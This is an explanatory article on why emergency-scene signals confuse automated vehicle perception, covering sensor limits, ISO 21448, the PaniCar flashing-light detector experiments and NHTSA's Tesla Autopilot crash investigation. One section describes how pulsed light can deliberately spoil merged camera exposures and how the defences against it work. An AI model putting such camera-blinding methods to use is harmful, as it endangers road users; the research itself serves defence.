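# How road signals made for human drivers mislead automated vehicles

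## Warning signals for drivers and how an automated vehicle reads them

Police officers, firefighters, road crews and school bus drivers use visual signals to warn other road users and guide them around danger. These signals include flashing lamps, parked fire engines, cones, flares, stop arms and hand gestures, all designed for people to read. An automated vehicle, one whose software controls both steering and speed, has to get the same information from camera images, laser reflections and radar echoes. Automated vehicles sometimes fail to do this, and have hit parked fire engines whose lights were flashing and driven past school buses with the stop arm out.

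Human drivers infer much of what the signals leave out. A fire engine parked at an angle across the right-hand lane closes that lane, even though it carries no sign to that effect. A driver works this out from the angle, the hoses, the people on foot and perhaps the memory of an earlier crash scene. Drivers rely on background knowledge in much the same way to interpret the other signals.

| Signal | What it asks of a driver | What the driver has to know already |
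|---|---|---|
| Flashing lamps on an emergency vehicle | Slow down, give room, expect something unusual | What the lamps require when the vehicle is moving, and what they require when it is parked |
| Blocking vehicle: a fire engine, patrol car or works truck across or ahead of a lane | Leave the lane | The vehicle closes the lane, and people may be working just beyond it |
| Cones | Follow the line they form | A slanting row closes a lane gradually, and the gaps between cones are not openings |
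| Flares | Keep clear of the line they mark | A few flares on the road can stand in for a row of cones |
| School bus stop arm | Stop, and stay stopped until the arm folds back | On most undivided roads the order also binds oncoming traffic |
| Retroreflective markings, which send light straight back towards its source | Nothing by themselves; they show where a vehicle or person is | A bright chevron pattern is often the back of a large vehicle, possibly a stationary one |
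| Hand signals | Stop, go or turn | The person has authority, is addressing this driver, and overrides the traffic lights |

In the United States, the common rulebook for traffic control devices is the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices. The Federal Highway Administration adopted its 11th edition through a rule in the Federal Register (2023), and California amends it for its own roads. *Control of Traffic Through Traffic Incident Management Areas* (2026), from the state's transport department, Caltrans, lists two main functions of traffic control at an incident scene: telling road users about the incident and showing them the path past it. Caltrans writes that flashing lamps provide "warning only" and "no effective traffic control", and that too many of them can confuse approaching drivers. It says agencies should reduce them as far as safety permits once a scene is secure. Software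 that recognised emergency scenes mainly by their flashing lamps would therefore have less evidence to detect some of the best-run ones.

The equipment also changes during an incident. Responders may begin with flares or light sticks, and Caltrans wants cones or similar devices in place as soon as practical after that. For a minor incident, expected to last under 30 minutes, Caltrans considers a formal lane closure generally impractical and leaves traffic control to the responders at the scene. An approaching vehicle may therefore encounter a long row of cones with fluorescent pink signs or a single officer with a flashlight.

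Warning lamps are probably the most ambiguous of these signals. Red and blue lamps coming up from behind mean "pull over". When the lamps are on a car parked on the shoulder, a Move Over law applies. Every state now has one, according to *Highway Incident On-Scene Lighting*, in the fire service magazine *Firehouse*, and it requires motorists to leave the lane beside the scene, or slow down if they cannot. On patrol cars moving slowly across a freeway, the same lamps can mean a traffic break, in which police hold all traffic behind the patrol cars. Changing lanes to pass, which is the right response to a car on the shoulder, would then be wrong.

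### How well warning lights work on people

Human drivers get these signals wrong too. *Effects of Emergency Vehicle Lighting Characteristics on Driver Perception and Behavior* (Bullough, 2021) cites figures showing that vehicles struck and killed 122 US police officers on or near the road between 2009 and 2018. For 2025, the FBI counted 11 such deaths, while the trade article *A Focus on Officer Traffic-Related Fatalities* gives 14 struck-by crashes, so the two figures evidently follow different counting rules. *Struck By Incidents*, from the Emergency Responder Safety Institute, puts the 2019 death toll across all emergency services at 44. These totals do not separate drivers who missed the lights from drivers who saw them and still hit someone.

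In a test by Bullough, brighter warning lamps caused more glare and were barely easier to see. Twenty volunteers drove past a mock incident scene at night, at no more than 30 mph, under 14 combinations of lighting and markings. Two tripods held lamps roughly where the rear edges of a large fire truck would be, and a black cut-out of a firefighter in a reflective vest stood next to them. The bright setting was about a third above the minimum that the National Fire Protection Association specifies for large fire trucks, and the dim setting was a third to a half of that minimum. Drivers rated both settings as easy to see, between +1.5 and +2 on a scale that ends at +2, but they rated the bright lamps about one point worse on a nine-point scale of glare.

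The same drivers spotted the firefighter about 25 feet later, or 0.6 seconds at that speed, when highly reflective chevron panels stood behind the lamps. That difference was not statistically significant by itself, but its interaction with brightness was, with a larger loss under the bright lamps. The journal version, *Effects of Emergency Vehicle Warning Lighting System Characteristics on Driver Perception* (Bullough, Parr and colleagues, 2025), states only that such markings "may decrease" a driver's ability to see responders. The data support little more than that, since they come from 20 people on a closed course.

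Bullough, Skinner and Rea (2019), in *Impacts of Flashing Emergency Lights and Vehicle-Mounted Illumination on Driver Visibility*, found that brighter flashing lights made pedestrians near the vehicle harder to see, as measured by how often people correctly detected the figure of a police officer. The colour of the lights made no difference to detection, but a little steady white light along the side of the model vehicle improved it significantly. Clothing also seems to matter. *Effects of Warning Lamps on Pedestrian Visibility and Driver Behavior* describes a night-time track test in which drivers left more room for mannequins representing emergency workers when the mannequins wore retroreflective material.

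### Driver assistance and automated driving systems

How much a misread signal matters depends on who is responsible for catching the mistake. The usual terms come from the engineering body SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5.

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 1 feature controls steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature, such as Tesla's Autopilot, controls both. At either level, a human driver must watch the road and the feature at all times and step in when the feature goes wrong. SAE International assigns this role by the system's design, not the person's behavior, so someone who has stopped paying attention still counts as the driver.

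At Level 3 and above, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system can bring itself to a safe stop without anyone's help, but it works only within its operational design domain, the places, weather and other conditions it was designed for. Level 5 has no such limits. Robotaxis operate at Level 4.

In one of SAE International's examples of a Level 3 handover, a car using an automated driving feature for freeway traffic jams reaches responders who are directing all traffic off at an exit after a serious crash. The system issues a request to intervene, and the person in the driver's seat takes over driving. A robotaxi with no one in the driver's seat has nobody on board to receive that request.

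### From the lamp to the brakes

Suppose a fire engine is parked at an angle across the right lane of a freeway at night with its red lights flashing, and an automated vehicle is approaching in that lane.

Of an automated vehicle's three main kinds of sensor, only cameras can register a lit lamp, the red of a stop arm or the words on a sign, because they record colour and brightness. A single camera does not measure distance directly, and a lamp much brighter than its surroundings can wash out the part of the image around it. One flash pattern in Bullough's experiment, typical of many fire trucks, lights the lamp for a total of 320 milliseconds in every 800. A camera that takes 30 short exposures a second would catch the lamp lit in roughly 10 frames out of 24, so two images of the same fire engine taken a moment apart can look quite different.

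Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The echo from an object 50 metres away returns after about a third of a microsecond, and thousands of such echoes give the object's shape, position and angle in daylight or darkness, but not its colour. Lidar alone can measure a patrol car's outline closely but cannot detect whether its warning lights are on. Small objects return few points. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, and a cone 70 centimetres tall catches about two rows of points. Very reflective surfaces can also disturb the measurement.

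Radar uses radio waves to measure an object's distance and, from the change in the echo's frequency, how fast the object is approaching or receding. It works in darkness and fog, but it gives only a coarse outline, cannot detect lights or colours, and gets a weak echo from plastic cones. Simple radars have difficulty telling a parked fire engine from a bridge or an overhead sign, because none of them is moving. Designers of driver assistance systems have often made the software discount echoes from stationary objects so that cars do not brake for every overpass.

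The object detector comes next. It is a neural network that finds objects in each camera image and gives each one a label, a position and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system discards any detection that scores below a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a fire engine scores 0.62 in one frame and 0.41 in the next, the system registers the fire engine in the first frame but not in the second. The PaniCar experiments found that flashing emergency lights can cause such swings. Lowering the threshold would keep more detections of real fire engines, but also more false detections of shadows and reflections, which would make the vehicle brake needlessly.

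An object tracker links detections of the same object across frames. Trackers commonly confirm an object only after several detections and drop it after several misses, so one miss does little harm, but a long run of misses can make the tracker drop the engine. A prediction module then estimates what each tracked object will do. For most trucks stopped in a freeway lane, it is reasonable to predict that the queue will move soon, but the engine may stay where it is for the next hour.

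Finally, the planner uses the outputs of perception and prediction to choose the vehicle's path and speed, weighing the risk of collision against traffic rules, the route and passenger comfort. If the output is only "truck, stationary", the planner has an obstacle to avoid but no information that the lane is closed. Another component has to infer the closure from the combination of the truck's angle, the lamps, the cones and the people. Some newer systems replace most of these stages with a single network that turns sensor data into a path. The same errors can occur in these systems, but investigators have fewer intermediate outputs to help tell them apart.

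When an automated driving system cannot resolve a situation, it can request remote assistance from staff outside the vehicle, who answer questions or suggest a path. SAE International distinguishes this from remote driving, in which a distant person steers or brakes in real time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the system in its robotaxis sends an agent a specific request and can use or reject the agent's advice. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43, which can work only if few vehicles need help at once.

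This safeguard has two weaknesses. Agents respond to requests rather than watching the vehicles continuously, so if the software misses the fire engine or mislabels it with high confidence, no request goes out. The agent can also be wrong. All seven companies questioned by Senator Edward J. Markey's office in 2026 gave assurances that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, cites a federal finding that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. All seven declined to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, so outsiders cannot judge how much the vehicles still rely on people to read unusual signals.

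### Four places where the reading can fail

The fire engine can defeat the approaching vehicle in four different ways.

A warning signal can degrade the sensor data that an automated vehicle uses to detect it. Glare from the lamps can wash out part of the camera image, and a reflective panel can return so much laser light that the lidar data become unreliable.

In a missed detection, the sensor data are good enough, but the detector gives the fire engine too low a score or no score at all, so the planner treats the lane as empty. This can happen when the engine stands at an angle that was rare in the training images.

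The software can detect a fire engine but mistake it for something else, such as a truck in a queue or a delivery van that has stopped briefly. The vehicle then avoids hitting the engine, but waits behind it or pulls around it into the area where firefighters are working.

A signal is outweighed when the system correctly identifies a closed lane but the planner gives more weight to something else. That might be leaving a fast lane quickly, keeping off a solid line or following a remote agent's suggestion.

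One of these failures can lead to another, as when glare lowers a detector's score, but they need different remedies. A better camera won't fix a planner that ranks its rules badly, and more training images of fire engines won't teach a system that a row of flares closes a lane. The four failures can look identical to a witness, who sees only a car driving where it should not, so investigators usually need the vehicle's logs to tell which one occurred.

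### ISO 21448 and failures in which nothing breaks

None of these failures requires a broken part. The camera works and the code runs as written, but the vehicle still heads for the fire engine. ISO 26262, the older safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions and assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses hazards that arise without a malfunction.

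The ISO standard's central term is functional insufficiency, which comes in two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in what the designers required of the system. The standard's 2021 draft gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification left them out. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the example of an object detector that misses too many of the obstacles in front of it.

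An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition activates it. The standard defines a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario" that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with foreseeable misuse. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives a simple example, in which a cruise control system has a radar with a field of view too narrow for bends. This does no harm on a straight road, but when there is a slower vehicle ahead on a curve, the system brakes too late and the car hits it. The narrow field of view is the insufficiency, and the slower vehicle on the curve is the triggering condition.

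Under this scheme, the fire engine's flashing lamp can be part of the triggering condition for a crash, even though it is there to prevent one. Degraded data and missed detections are mostly performance insufficiencies. An outweighed signal is usually a specification insufficiency, because somebody ranked the rules or failed to foresee that they would conflict. A wrong meaning is a specification insufficiency if the designers never provided for a blocking vehicle, and a performance insufficiency if they did but built a classifier that is poor at recognising one.

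*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises this vocabulary as circular, because the standard explains insufficiencies and triggering conditions in terms of hazardous behaviour and so cannot use them to define it. This is a problem for calculating risk, but less of a problem for sorting crashes by cause. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects on more practical grounds that safety within defined conditions is not enough for a vehicle without a driver, because somebody or something must also keep it from operating outside them, and by default that task falls to the automated system. A crash scene can appear on any street where a robotaxi is allowed to drive, and the system has to recognise the scene before it can decide that the vehicle should not be there.

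ISO applies the standard to automation Levels 1 to 5, and to remote assistance where that can create a hazard. The standard also covers information the vehicle receives from maps or roadside radio, so a digital warning can have functional insufficiencies too. The 2021 draft considered traffic law only where breaking a rule could endanger someone, so a robotaxi could satisfy the draft's test and still disobey a police officer's raised hand.

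## Flashing emergency lights and camera-based detection: the PaniCar experiments

In late 2024, researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and the Japanese firm Fujitsu announced that flashing emergency lights can lower an object detector's confidence in a car it had detected easily a moment earlier. They called the effect EpileptiCar, and technology reporters soon covered it, including Hope (2024) in *Self-Driving Cars Confused by Flashing Emergency Lights, Study Finds*. The team later added more cameras, brought in co-authors from the University of California, Irvine, and renamed the effect PaniCar. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account in *PaniCar*, a preprint from May.

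The work began with 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. The team had neither Tesla's software nor footage of the crashes, so they narrowed their question to how flashing roof lights affect a detector's confidence score for a parked car, which they could test on a university campus.

### From lens flare to a lost detection

The problem starts in the camera lens, where some of the light from a bright lamp scatters or bounces between glass surfaces on its way to the sensor. *Disentangle Nighttime Lens Flares* (2025) attributes the streaks and glows in night photographs to this stray light, known as lens flare. Scratches and small manufacturing faults make it worse. The flare also lands on parts of the picture where there is no lamp.

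Some of the lamp's flare covers the car in the image, changing the car's colours and brightness but not its shape. A detector learns what cars look like from training pictures, and probably few of those show a car behind blue light, so its confidence score drops. When the lamp goes dark, the flare disappears and the score recovers until the next flash.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. In the main recordings, the lamps were off for the first half and on for the second, while the car and camera stayed put, so the lamps almost certainly cause the swings in confidence. The evidence for the colour step is weaker. Feldman and colleagues compared the car's colours in one frame with the lamps off and one with the lamps on, and found a clear difference, but they did not test whether changing the colours alone would change the score.

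### What the recordings showed

The team filmed with seven commercial driver assistance cameras. Five were dashcams with warning features, from HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing. The other two came from Level 2 systems: the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, and a camera from a company the team calls "manufacturer C". The team used all seven only to record footage, which it then ran through four publicly available detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN). All four were trained to recognise cars on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs.

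For the basic test, the researchers put red and blue lamps from an online shop on a white Honda Civic and filmed it with the Tesla camera for 30 seconds. With the lamps off, the detectors scored the car steadily above 0.9. With the lamps on, the scores of YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4. In the most striking pair of frames, SSD gave the car 0.98 with the lamps off and 0.03 with them on, but a single pair doesn't show how often scores fall that far.

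The swings in confidence also matched the rhythm of the flashing lamps. Using a recording from the AZDOME dashcam, the team applied a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, to each detector's confidence over time. All four detectors showed a peak near 1.3 cycles per second, which appeared only when the lamps were on. A light sensor pointed at the same type of lamp in a laboratory showed a peak at the same frequency. This rate is realistic, since the fire truck flash pattern in Bullough's driving experiment repeats every 0.8 seconds, or 1.25 times a second.

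At 1.3 cycles per second, one cycle lasts about 0.77 seconds. In that time, a camera that takes 24 frames a second records about 18 frames, and a car at 30 metres per second (67 mph) travels 23 metres. If the score stays too low for a fifth of the cycle, the detector loses the parked vehicle for three or four frames, or about 4.6 metres of travel. This short gap matters more if the software requires a long unbroken run of detections before it brakes hard. A system that required 20 good frames in a row would never get them, because the flashing would interrupt detection once every 18 frames or so.

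Darkness made the effect much stronger. The researchers set a phone camera five metres from a grey Ford Fiesta and filmed it ten times, at 15-minute intervals, as daylight faded. Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence score with the lamps on was 0.95 in the brightest light and 0.59 in complete darkness. Both scores are above a threshold of 0.5, so at that threshold the detector's confidence fluctuated in this set-up but it still detected the car. It did lose the car in some recordings made with other lamps, cameras or distances.

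The paper's appendices cover a series of smaller tests, all with the phone camera and with results for Faster R-CNN:

| What the team varied | Settings | Effect on the swings in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shutter speed | 1/500 to 1/30 of a second | Slower shutter, wider swings |
| ISO (the camera's sensitivity setting) | 300 to 3200 | Higher ISO, narrower swings |
| Frame rate | 24 to 120 frames a second | None |
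| Lamp colour | Blue, yellow, red | None; wide swings with all three |
| Colour of the car | White, silver, yellow, red | The 1.3-cycle rhythm appeared with all four |
| Viewing angle | Five angles | Present at all of them, mildest at one |
| Distance | 3 to 30 metres | Average confidence best at 10 metres, worse nearer and farther |

The shutter and ISO results are hard to reconcile, because a slower shutter and a higher ISO both brighten the whole picture, yet one widened the swings and the other narrowed them. Each setting had only one 30-second recording, so some of this could be chance.

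At 3 metres the flare filled much of the image, and at 30 metres the car took up less than 1% of the frame and vanished behind the glare. In the worst frames at both distances, Faster R-CNN did not detect the car at all. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 64 metres to stop, even with hard braking at 7 metres per second squared. All the measured distances therefore fall inside the range where a freeway driver, human or automated, should already have been braking. The trend beyond 10 metres suggests that detection gets worse at longer distances, but the team did not test them.

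### Why object trackers did not help

Feldman and colleagues concluded that object trackers, which might be expected to bridge a gap of a few frames, do not compensate for the lost detections. They tried three well-known trackers, OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack, on top of Faster R-CNN with the AZDOME recording. The confidence signal rose and fell much as it had without a tracker.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The team plotted confidence over time, which does not show whether the tracker kept following the parked car during the dips. A tracker can follow an object through a few missed detections without raising the detector's score, and ByteTrack in particular uses low-scoring detections that other trackers discard. Measuring how often each tracker lost the car, and for how long, would be more useful.

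### Detection thresholds and false alarms

Any plausible threshold would keep the Tesla-camera frame that scored 0.98 and discard the one that scored 0.03. Most frames score somewhere in between, so the choice of threshold affects whether they are kept.

The team used the AZDOME camera to film 14 flash patterns, seven from a set of blue lamps and seven from a set of red and blue lamps. With the blue set, Faster R-CNN detected the car in 90% of frames at a confidence threshold of 0.9. With the red and blue set, 20% of the scores were below 0.4, so the detector would miss the car in at least a fifth of frames at the same 0.9 threshold.

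The test of single colours found wide swings with all of them, so red lamps are not necessarily worse than blue ones. The two sets were different products, and their brightness or flash patterns may explain the difference. The paper does not separate these effects.

Lowering the threshold is the obvious response, but it produces more false alarms. For a related purpose, Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues (2026), in *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection*, trained a network to find lit blue lamps, using about 3,000 images of European emergency vehicles from YouTube videos. Lowering its threshold from 0.75 to 0.50 raised the share of vehicles it found in the test images from 81.6% to 97.3%, but reduced the share of its reports that were correct from 97.9% to 89.3%.

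For every 1,000 emergency vehicles, these figures imply 27 misses and about 117 false alarms with the lower threshold, and 184 misses and about 18 false alarms with the higher one. A false alarm does little harm when the system only shows a message on the dashboard, as the Valencia team intended. But if the system brakes the car by itself on a freeway, the vehicle behind may hit it.

Carmakers settle this trade-off differently, according to a WIRED article that Ben-Gurion University reposted as *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*. A system tuned towards caution might brake hard for a toddler-shaped cardboard box, while one that acts only on near-certainty might drive into a vehicle it had detected with less certainty. No threshold suits a parked car whose score swings between 0.98 and 0.03 within a few frames, so both kinds of system have trouble with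 it.

### Caracetamol, the proposed fix

Feldman and colleagues first tried removing the flare before detection, using four existing flare removal programs on video of real emergency vehicles. None helped much. Every program lowered Faster R-CNN's average, from 0.63 on untreated frames to between 0.44 and 0.59 on cleaned ones. YOLOv3 averaged 0.50 on untreated frames and at best 0.51 after cleaning. Three of the four programs also took at least 40 milliseconds per frame on either of two powerful graphics cards, longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames a second.

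Newer flare-removal methods have had better results on still images. In examples from *FlareX* (2025), a detector missed bicycles and motorcycles behind flare but found them after the flare was removed. *LightsOut* (2025) improved detection with YOLOv11, a more recent detector, by filling in the scene beyond the edge of the photograph, where the light source often is, before removing the flare. It works less well when flare covers much of the image, as it would for a camera close to a fire engine at night. These results don't show whether either method would steady a detector through several seconds of flashing.

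The PaniCar team's own remedy is Caracetamol, named after the painkiller paracetamol. It handles each frame in four steps:

1. A denoiser, which is a small neural network, removes the flare from a copy of the frame. The team trained it on roughly 1,000 pictures with emergency lights and 1,000 without.
2. A retrained copy of the car's object detector examines the cleaned frame. Its training set was 100,000 driving pictures, and the team had added artificial red or blue flare to the night-time ones.
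3. The original detector examines the original frame, so that the system keeps everything it would have found anyway.
4. A combiner merges the two lists of detections.

Feldman and colleagues write on the project's web page that the 2024 design first used a classifier to check for flashing lights, and that specially trained detectors then worked alongside the original one. The design had no denoiser.

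The team tested the main parts on YouTube footage of emergency vehicles. In the figures below, "retrained" means trained on pictures to which a simple script added flare. The lowest and highest scores appear to be averages across videos.

| Detector | Average score | Share above 0.5 | Share above 0.8 | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, original | 0.50 | 51% | 24% | 0.18 | 0.86 |
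| YOLOv3, original with denoiser | 0.48 | 46% | 17% | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| YOLOv3, retrained | 0.54 | 89% | 0% | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| YOLOv3, retrained with denoiser | 0.71 | 100% | 7% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Faster R-CNN, original | 0.63 | 71% | 28% | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Faster R-CNN, retrained | 0.80 | 91% | 62% | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Faster R-CNN, retrained with denoiser | 0.81 | 95% | 61% | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| SSD, original | 0.49 | 47% | 23% | 0.20 | 0.85 |
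| SSD, retrained with denoiser | 0.56 | 56% | 21% | 0.23 | 0.93 |

For YOLOv3, the treatment narrowed the range of scores. It eliminated the very low scores, as the team wanted, and raised the share above 0.5 from 51% to 100%. But it also eliminated most of the very high scores, reducing the share above 0.8 from 24% to 7%. A car whose software used a threshold of 0.5 would nearly double its detections, while one with a threshold of 0.8 would lose more than two thirds of them.

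Faster R-CNN improved at both thresholds. Nearly all of the improvement came from retraining, and the denoiser added 0.01 to its average. SSD improved little, and its scores became slightly less stable. The paper's headline improvement of 0.20 in average confidence covers only YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN.

The original detectors were trained on everyday photographs, while the retrained ones were trained on tens of thousands of nighttime driving scenes. Some of the improvement may come from the driving scenes rather than the artificial flare. Retraining the same detectors on the same pictures without added flare would have shown how much of the improvement came from the scenes alone.

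#### Does Caracetamol raise more false alarms?

The paper does not measure how often the detectors reported a car where there was none. All of its measures concern the confidence scores that the detectors gave to cars: the average, lowest, highest, range, and shares above various thresholds. A program that reported a car with a score of 0.71 in every frame, even on an empty road, would match the treated YOLOv3 on average confidence and beat it on stability.

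A real detector could well have a milder version of this problem. If it has learned to give higher scores to hazy, washed-out shapes, it may do so even when the shapes aren't cars. The team placed the artificial lights at random in the training pictures, which should discourage a detector from learning that a flashing light always means a car. A test on ordinary night-time streets, with lit shop signs and wet roads, could show whether this worked by counting the false detections at each threshold.

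The combiner keeps everything the original detector finds, so it would probably restore some of YOLOv3's lost high scores. But unless it also filters the two detectors' results, it would pass on the false alarms of both. The published scores are for the denoiser with a single detector, so they don't show how the combined system would perform.

The reported speed also leaves out the original detector in step 3. On the slower graphics card, the denoiser takes 5 milliseconds per frame and retrained YOLOv3 takes 21, for a reported total of 26 milliseconds, or 38 frames a second. If the original detector ran on the same processor after the others and took another 21 milliseconds, the total would be 47 milliseconds, or about 21 frames a second. A second processor could run it in parallel, at extra cost. With Faster R-CNN, the denoiser and one detector already take 37 milliseconds on that card,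 or 27 frames a second.

#### Looking for the lamp instead

Caracetamol treats the flashing lamp as noise to remove, whereas the network from Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues is designed to detect the lamp and works better in the dark. In tests with a parked car and one small blue light 50 metres away, the network detected the light in 93.1% of frames at night and 22.9% by day. At 30 metres, it detected nearly every flash in both conditions.

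The two kinds of detector could therefore complement each other, since one performs worst at night and the other by day. However, this lamp detector was trained on blue European lights, so it may miss the red lights on many American fire engines. It can report a lamp's direction to within about three degrees, but the system still has to detect the vehicle itself to determine whether it is blocking the lane.

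### What the results mean for real vehicles

These experiments differ most from real driving in the detection software used. Carmakers train their own detectors on their own footage, which may include many emergency scenes. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector, and they say their findings may differ from the real causes of the Tesla crashes. On the project page, they answer "We do not know" to the question of whether the effect explains those crashes.

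The tested detectors also never drove a vehicle, so their low scores never affected braking. According to an earlier survey cited in the PaniCar paper, errors in one AI component "do not necessarily lead to system-level effects" such as collisions. A moving car captures many images of a parked one from changing distances and angles, and its planner may need detections from only some of them.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) comes closer to a driving test, although it used a partly hidden stop sign instead of flashing lights. As a real vehicle approached at 10 mph, its detectors identified the sign with high confidence from about 28 metres to 12 metres away, then their confidence dropped abruptly. According to the paper, such a drop could make a vehicle stop braking after it has started. The same concern is reasonable for flashing lights but has not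 yet been tested.

Lidar and radar might detect objects that the camera misses, since lens flare doesn't affect them. The PaniCar experiments used neither, so their results apply most directly to cars that rely on cameras alone. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiments on a carmaker's own detector.

Some press coverage went beyond the findings. The Autopian's *flashing lights can also cause cars to have digital epileptic seizures* reported that the researchers had found the effect in cars with systems like Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, but they had tested neither system. Ben Nassi, one of the authors, was more careful in the WIRED article, saying "I do not claim that I know why Teslas crash into emergency vehicles".

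The team sent its findings to the camera makers, to Tesla and to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA replied that it knew of some driver assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". This admission is significant because it concerns systems on the road, but it leaves open whether the lights caused the poor response. Tesla thanked the researchers and told them that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws. That description fits lamps set up to confuse cars, but not the lights of a fire engine at a crash.

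WIRED also asked two outside researchers about the work. Earlence Fernandes of the University of California, San Diego, thought the research was sound and compared the effect to emergency flashers briefly blinding a person. Bryan Reimer of the MIT AgeLab was more concerned about testing. He wanted carmakers to do "repeatable, robust validation" to uncover such blind spots, and he worried that some were moving faster than they could test.

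### LED flicker, rolling shutters and merged exposures

The flashes in the PaniCar experiments were slow enough for anyone to see. Many LED lamps also blink hundreds of times a second, too fast for people to notice, because rapid switching is a convenient way to control their brightness. A camera with a very short exposure can take its whole picture while the lamp is off, so a lamp that looks lit to people appears unlit in the image. This effect, called LED flicker, is almost the reverse of PaniCar, because the camera gets too little of the lamp's light instead of too much.

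Fast blinking has a further effect on cameras with a rolling shutter, which scan the picture line by line. Lines scanned while the lamp is on come out bright and the others dark, so the picture has stripes. *Visible Light Communication using Led-Based AR Markers for Robot Localization* (2026) gives the width of a stripe, in lines, as

w = (n / T) × 1 / (2f)

where n is the number of lines in the picture and f is the number of blinks per second. The paper calls T the exposure time, but the formula makes most sense if T is the time the camera takes to scan all the lines. Suppose a camera scans 1,000 lines in 20 milliseconds. A lamp that blinks 500 times a second produces stripes 50 lines wide. At 1.3 flashes a second the answer is about 19,000 lines, many times the height of the picture. Emergency flashes at that rate therefore change whole frames at a time, and stripes come from faster blinking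 within a flash.

*SoK* (2024), a survey of camera security in automated vehicles, notes that many automotive sensors already have some protection against flicker. *A review of IEEE P2020 flicker metrics* (Deegan, 2022) describes three agreed ways to measure it, which cover how strongly a light appears to vary, how well the camera can distinguish the light from the background, and how well the camera suppresses the variation. The IEEE, an engineering standards body, has since published a standard set of tests for the image quality of automotive cameras (IEEE, 2025). Such tests make cameras easier to compare, but better images don't guarantee steadier detection. The PaniCar team found that removing flare improved the images but not the detections.

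A common protection is to use a longer exposure, so the camera is more likely to catch a traffic light while it is lit. In the PaniCar tests, however, longer exposures widened the swings in detection confidence. If that result holds up, a setting that helps with traffic lights could make parked police cars harder to detect, and engineers would have to test for both.

Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, which preserves detail in both the bright and the dark parts of a scene. The survey recommends this technique, called high dynamic range (HDR), as a defence against simple attempts to blind a camera with a bright light. But HDR relies on the lighting staying the same from one exposure to the next, and *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) showed that pulsed light can exploit this. If a pulse falls in one exposure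 and misses another, the camera has to merge exposures taken under different lighting, and the result can be darker than if there had been no extra light.

The researchers tested pulsed light on a parked car with a comma 3X, a camera unit that runs the open-source driver assistance software OpenPilot. In 23% of the frames, the part of the image containing a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness compared with the recording without pulses. The contrast between the cone and its background fell by as much as 90.8%. Without the pulses, the display showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object was in the way. With the pulses, it showed neither. The cone was the worst case of the three objects tested. The other two, a pedestrian and a speed limit sign, got brighter instead of darker, with glare around them.

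Domeke and colleagues are cautious about what their results imply. The light was close to the camera and pointed straight at it, and in their other tests the effect was weaker when the light was farther away, at an angle or in brighter surroundings. They did not show that OpenPilot's object detection or steering failed, and they did not test emergency lamps. On one home security camera, pulses at a regular rate darkened the picture while flashes at random rates brightened it, so timing matters. There is no particular reason to expect a fire engine's lamps to have disruptive timing. However, ordinary LED flicker can also disrupt merged exposures, even though no one intends it to.

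Someone could cause both effects deliberately. Feldman and colleagues point out that a person could use emergency lamps to disturb any passing car, or wait for a particular one, without access to the car or its software. As in accidental cases, the light needs a clear line to the camera, works best in the dark, and does not affect lidar or radar.

A camera could check its exposures against each other before merging them. Domeke and colleagues built a simple version of this defence that discards an exposure whose brightness doesn't fit with the others. In 756 simulated night-time cases, it found the spoiled exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The typical error in the final picture's brightness fell from 60% to 13%. However, the simulation always spoiled the longest of three exposures, which made detection easier than it would be on a road. The unoptimised program also added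 109 milliseconds per picture, during which a car at freeway speed travels more than three metres.

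## Tesla Autopilot crashes into parked emergency vehicles

The 16 crashes behind the PaniCar experiments come from a federal defect investigation. In August 2021, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE21-020, after eleven crashes between January 2018 and July 2021 in which Teslas on Autopilot hit vehicles stopped at emergency scenes. The agency later added six crashes and dropped one, in Laguna Beach, California, because the struck vehicle was parked out of traffic with no lights on. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes the remaining sixteen and upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, a stage that often comes before a recall.

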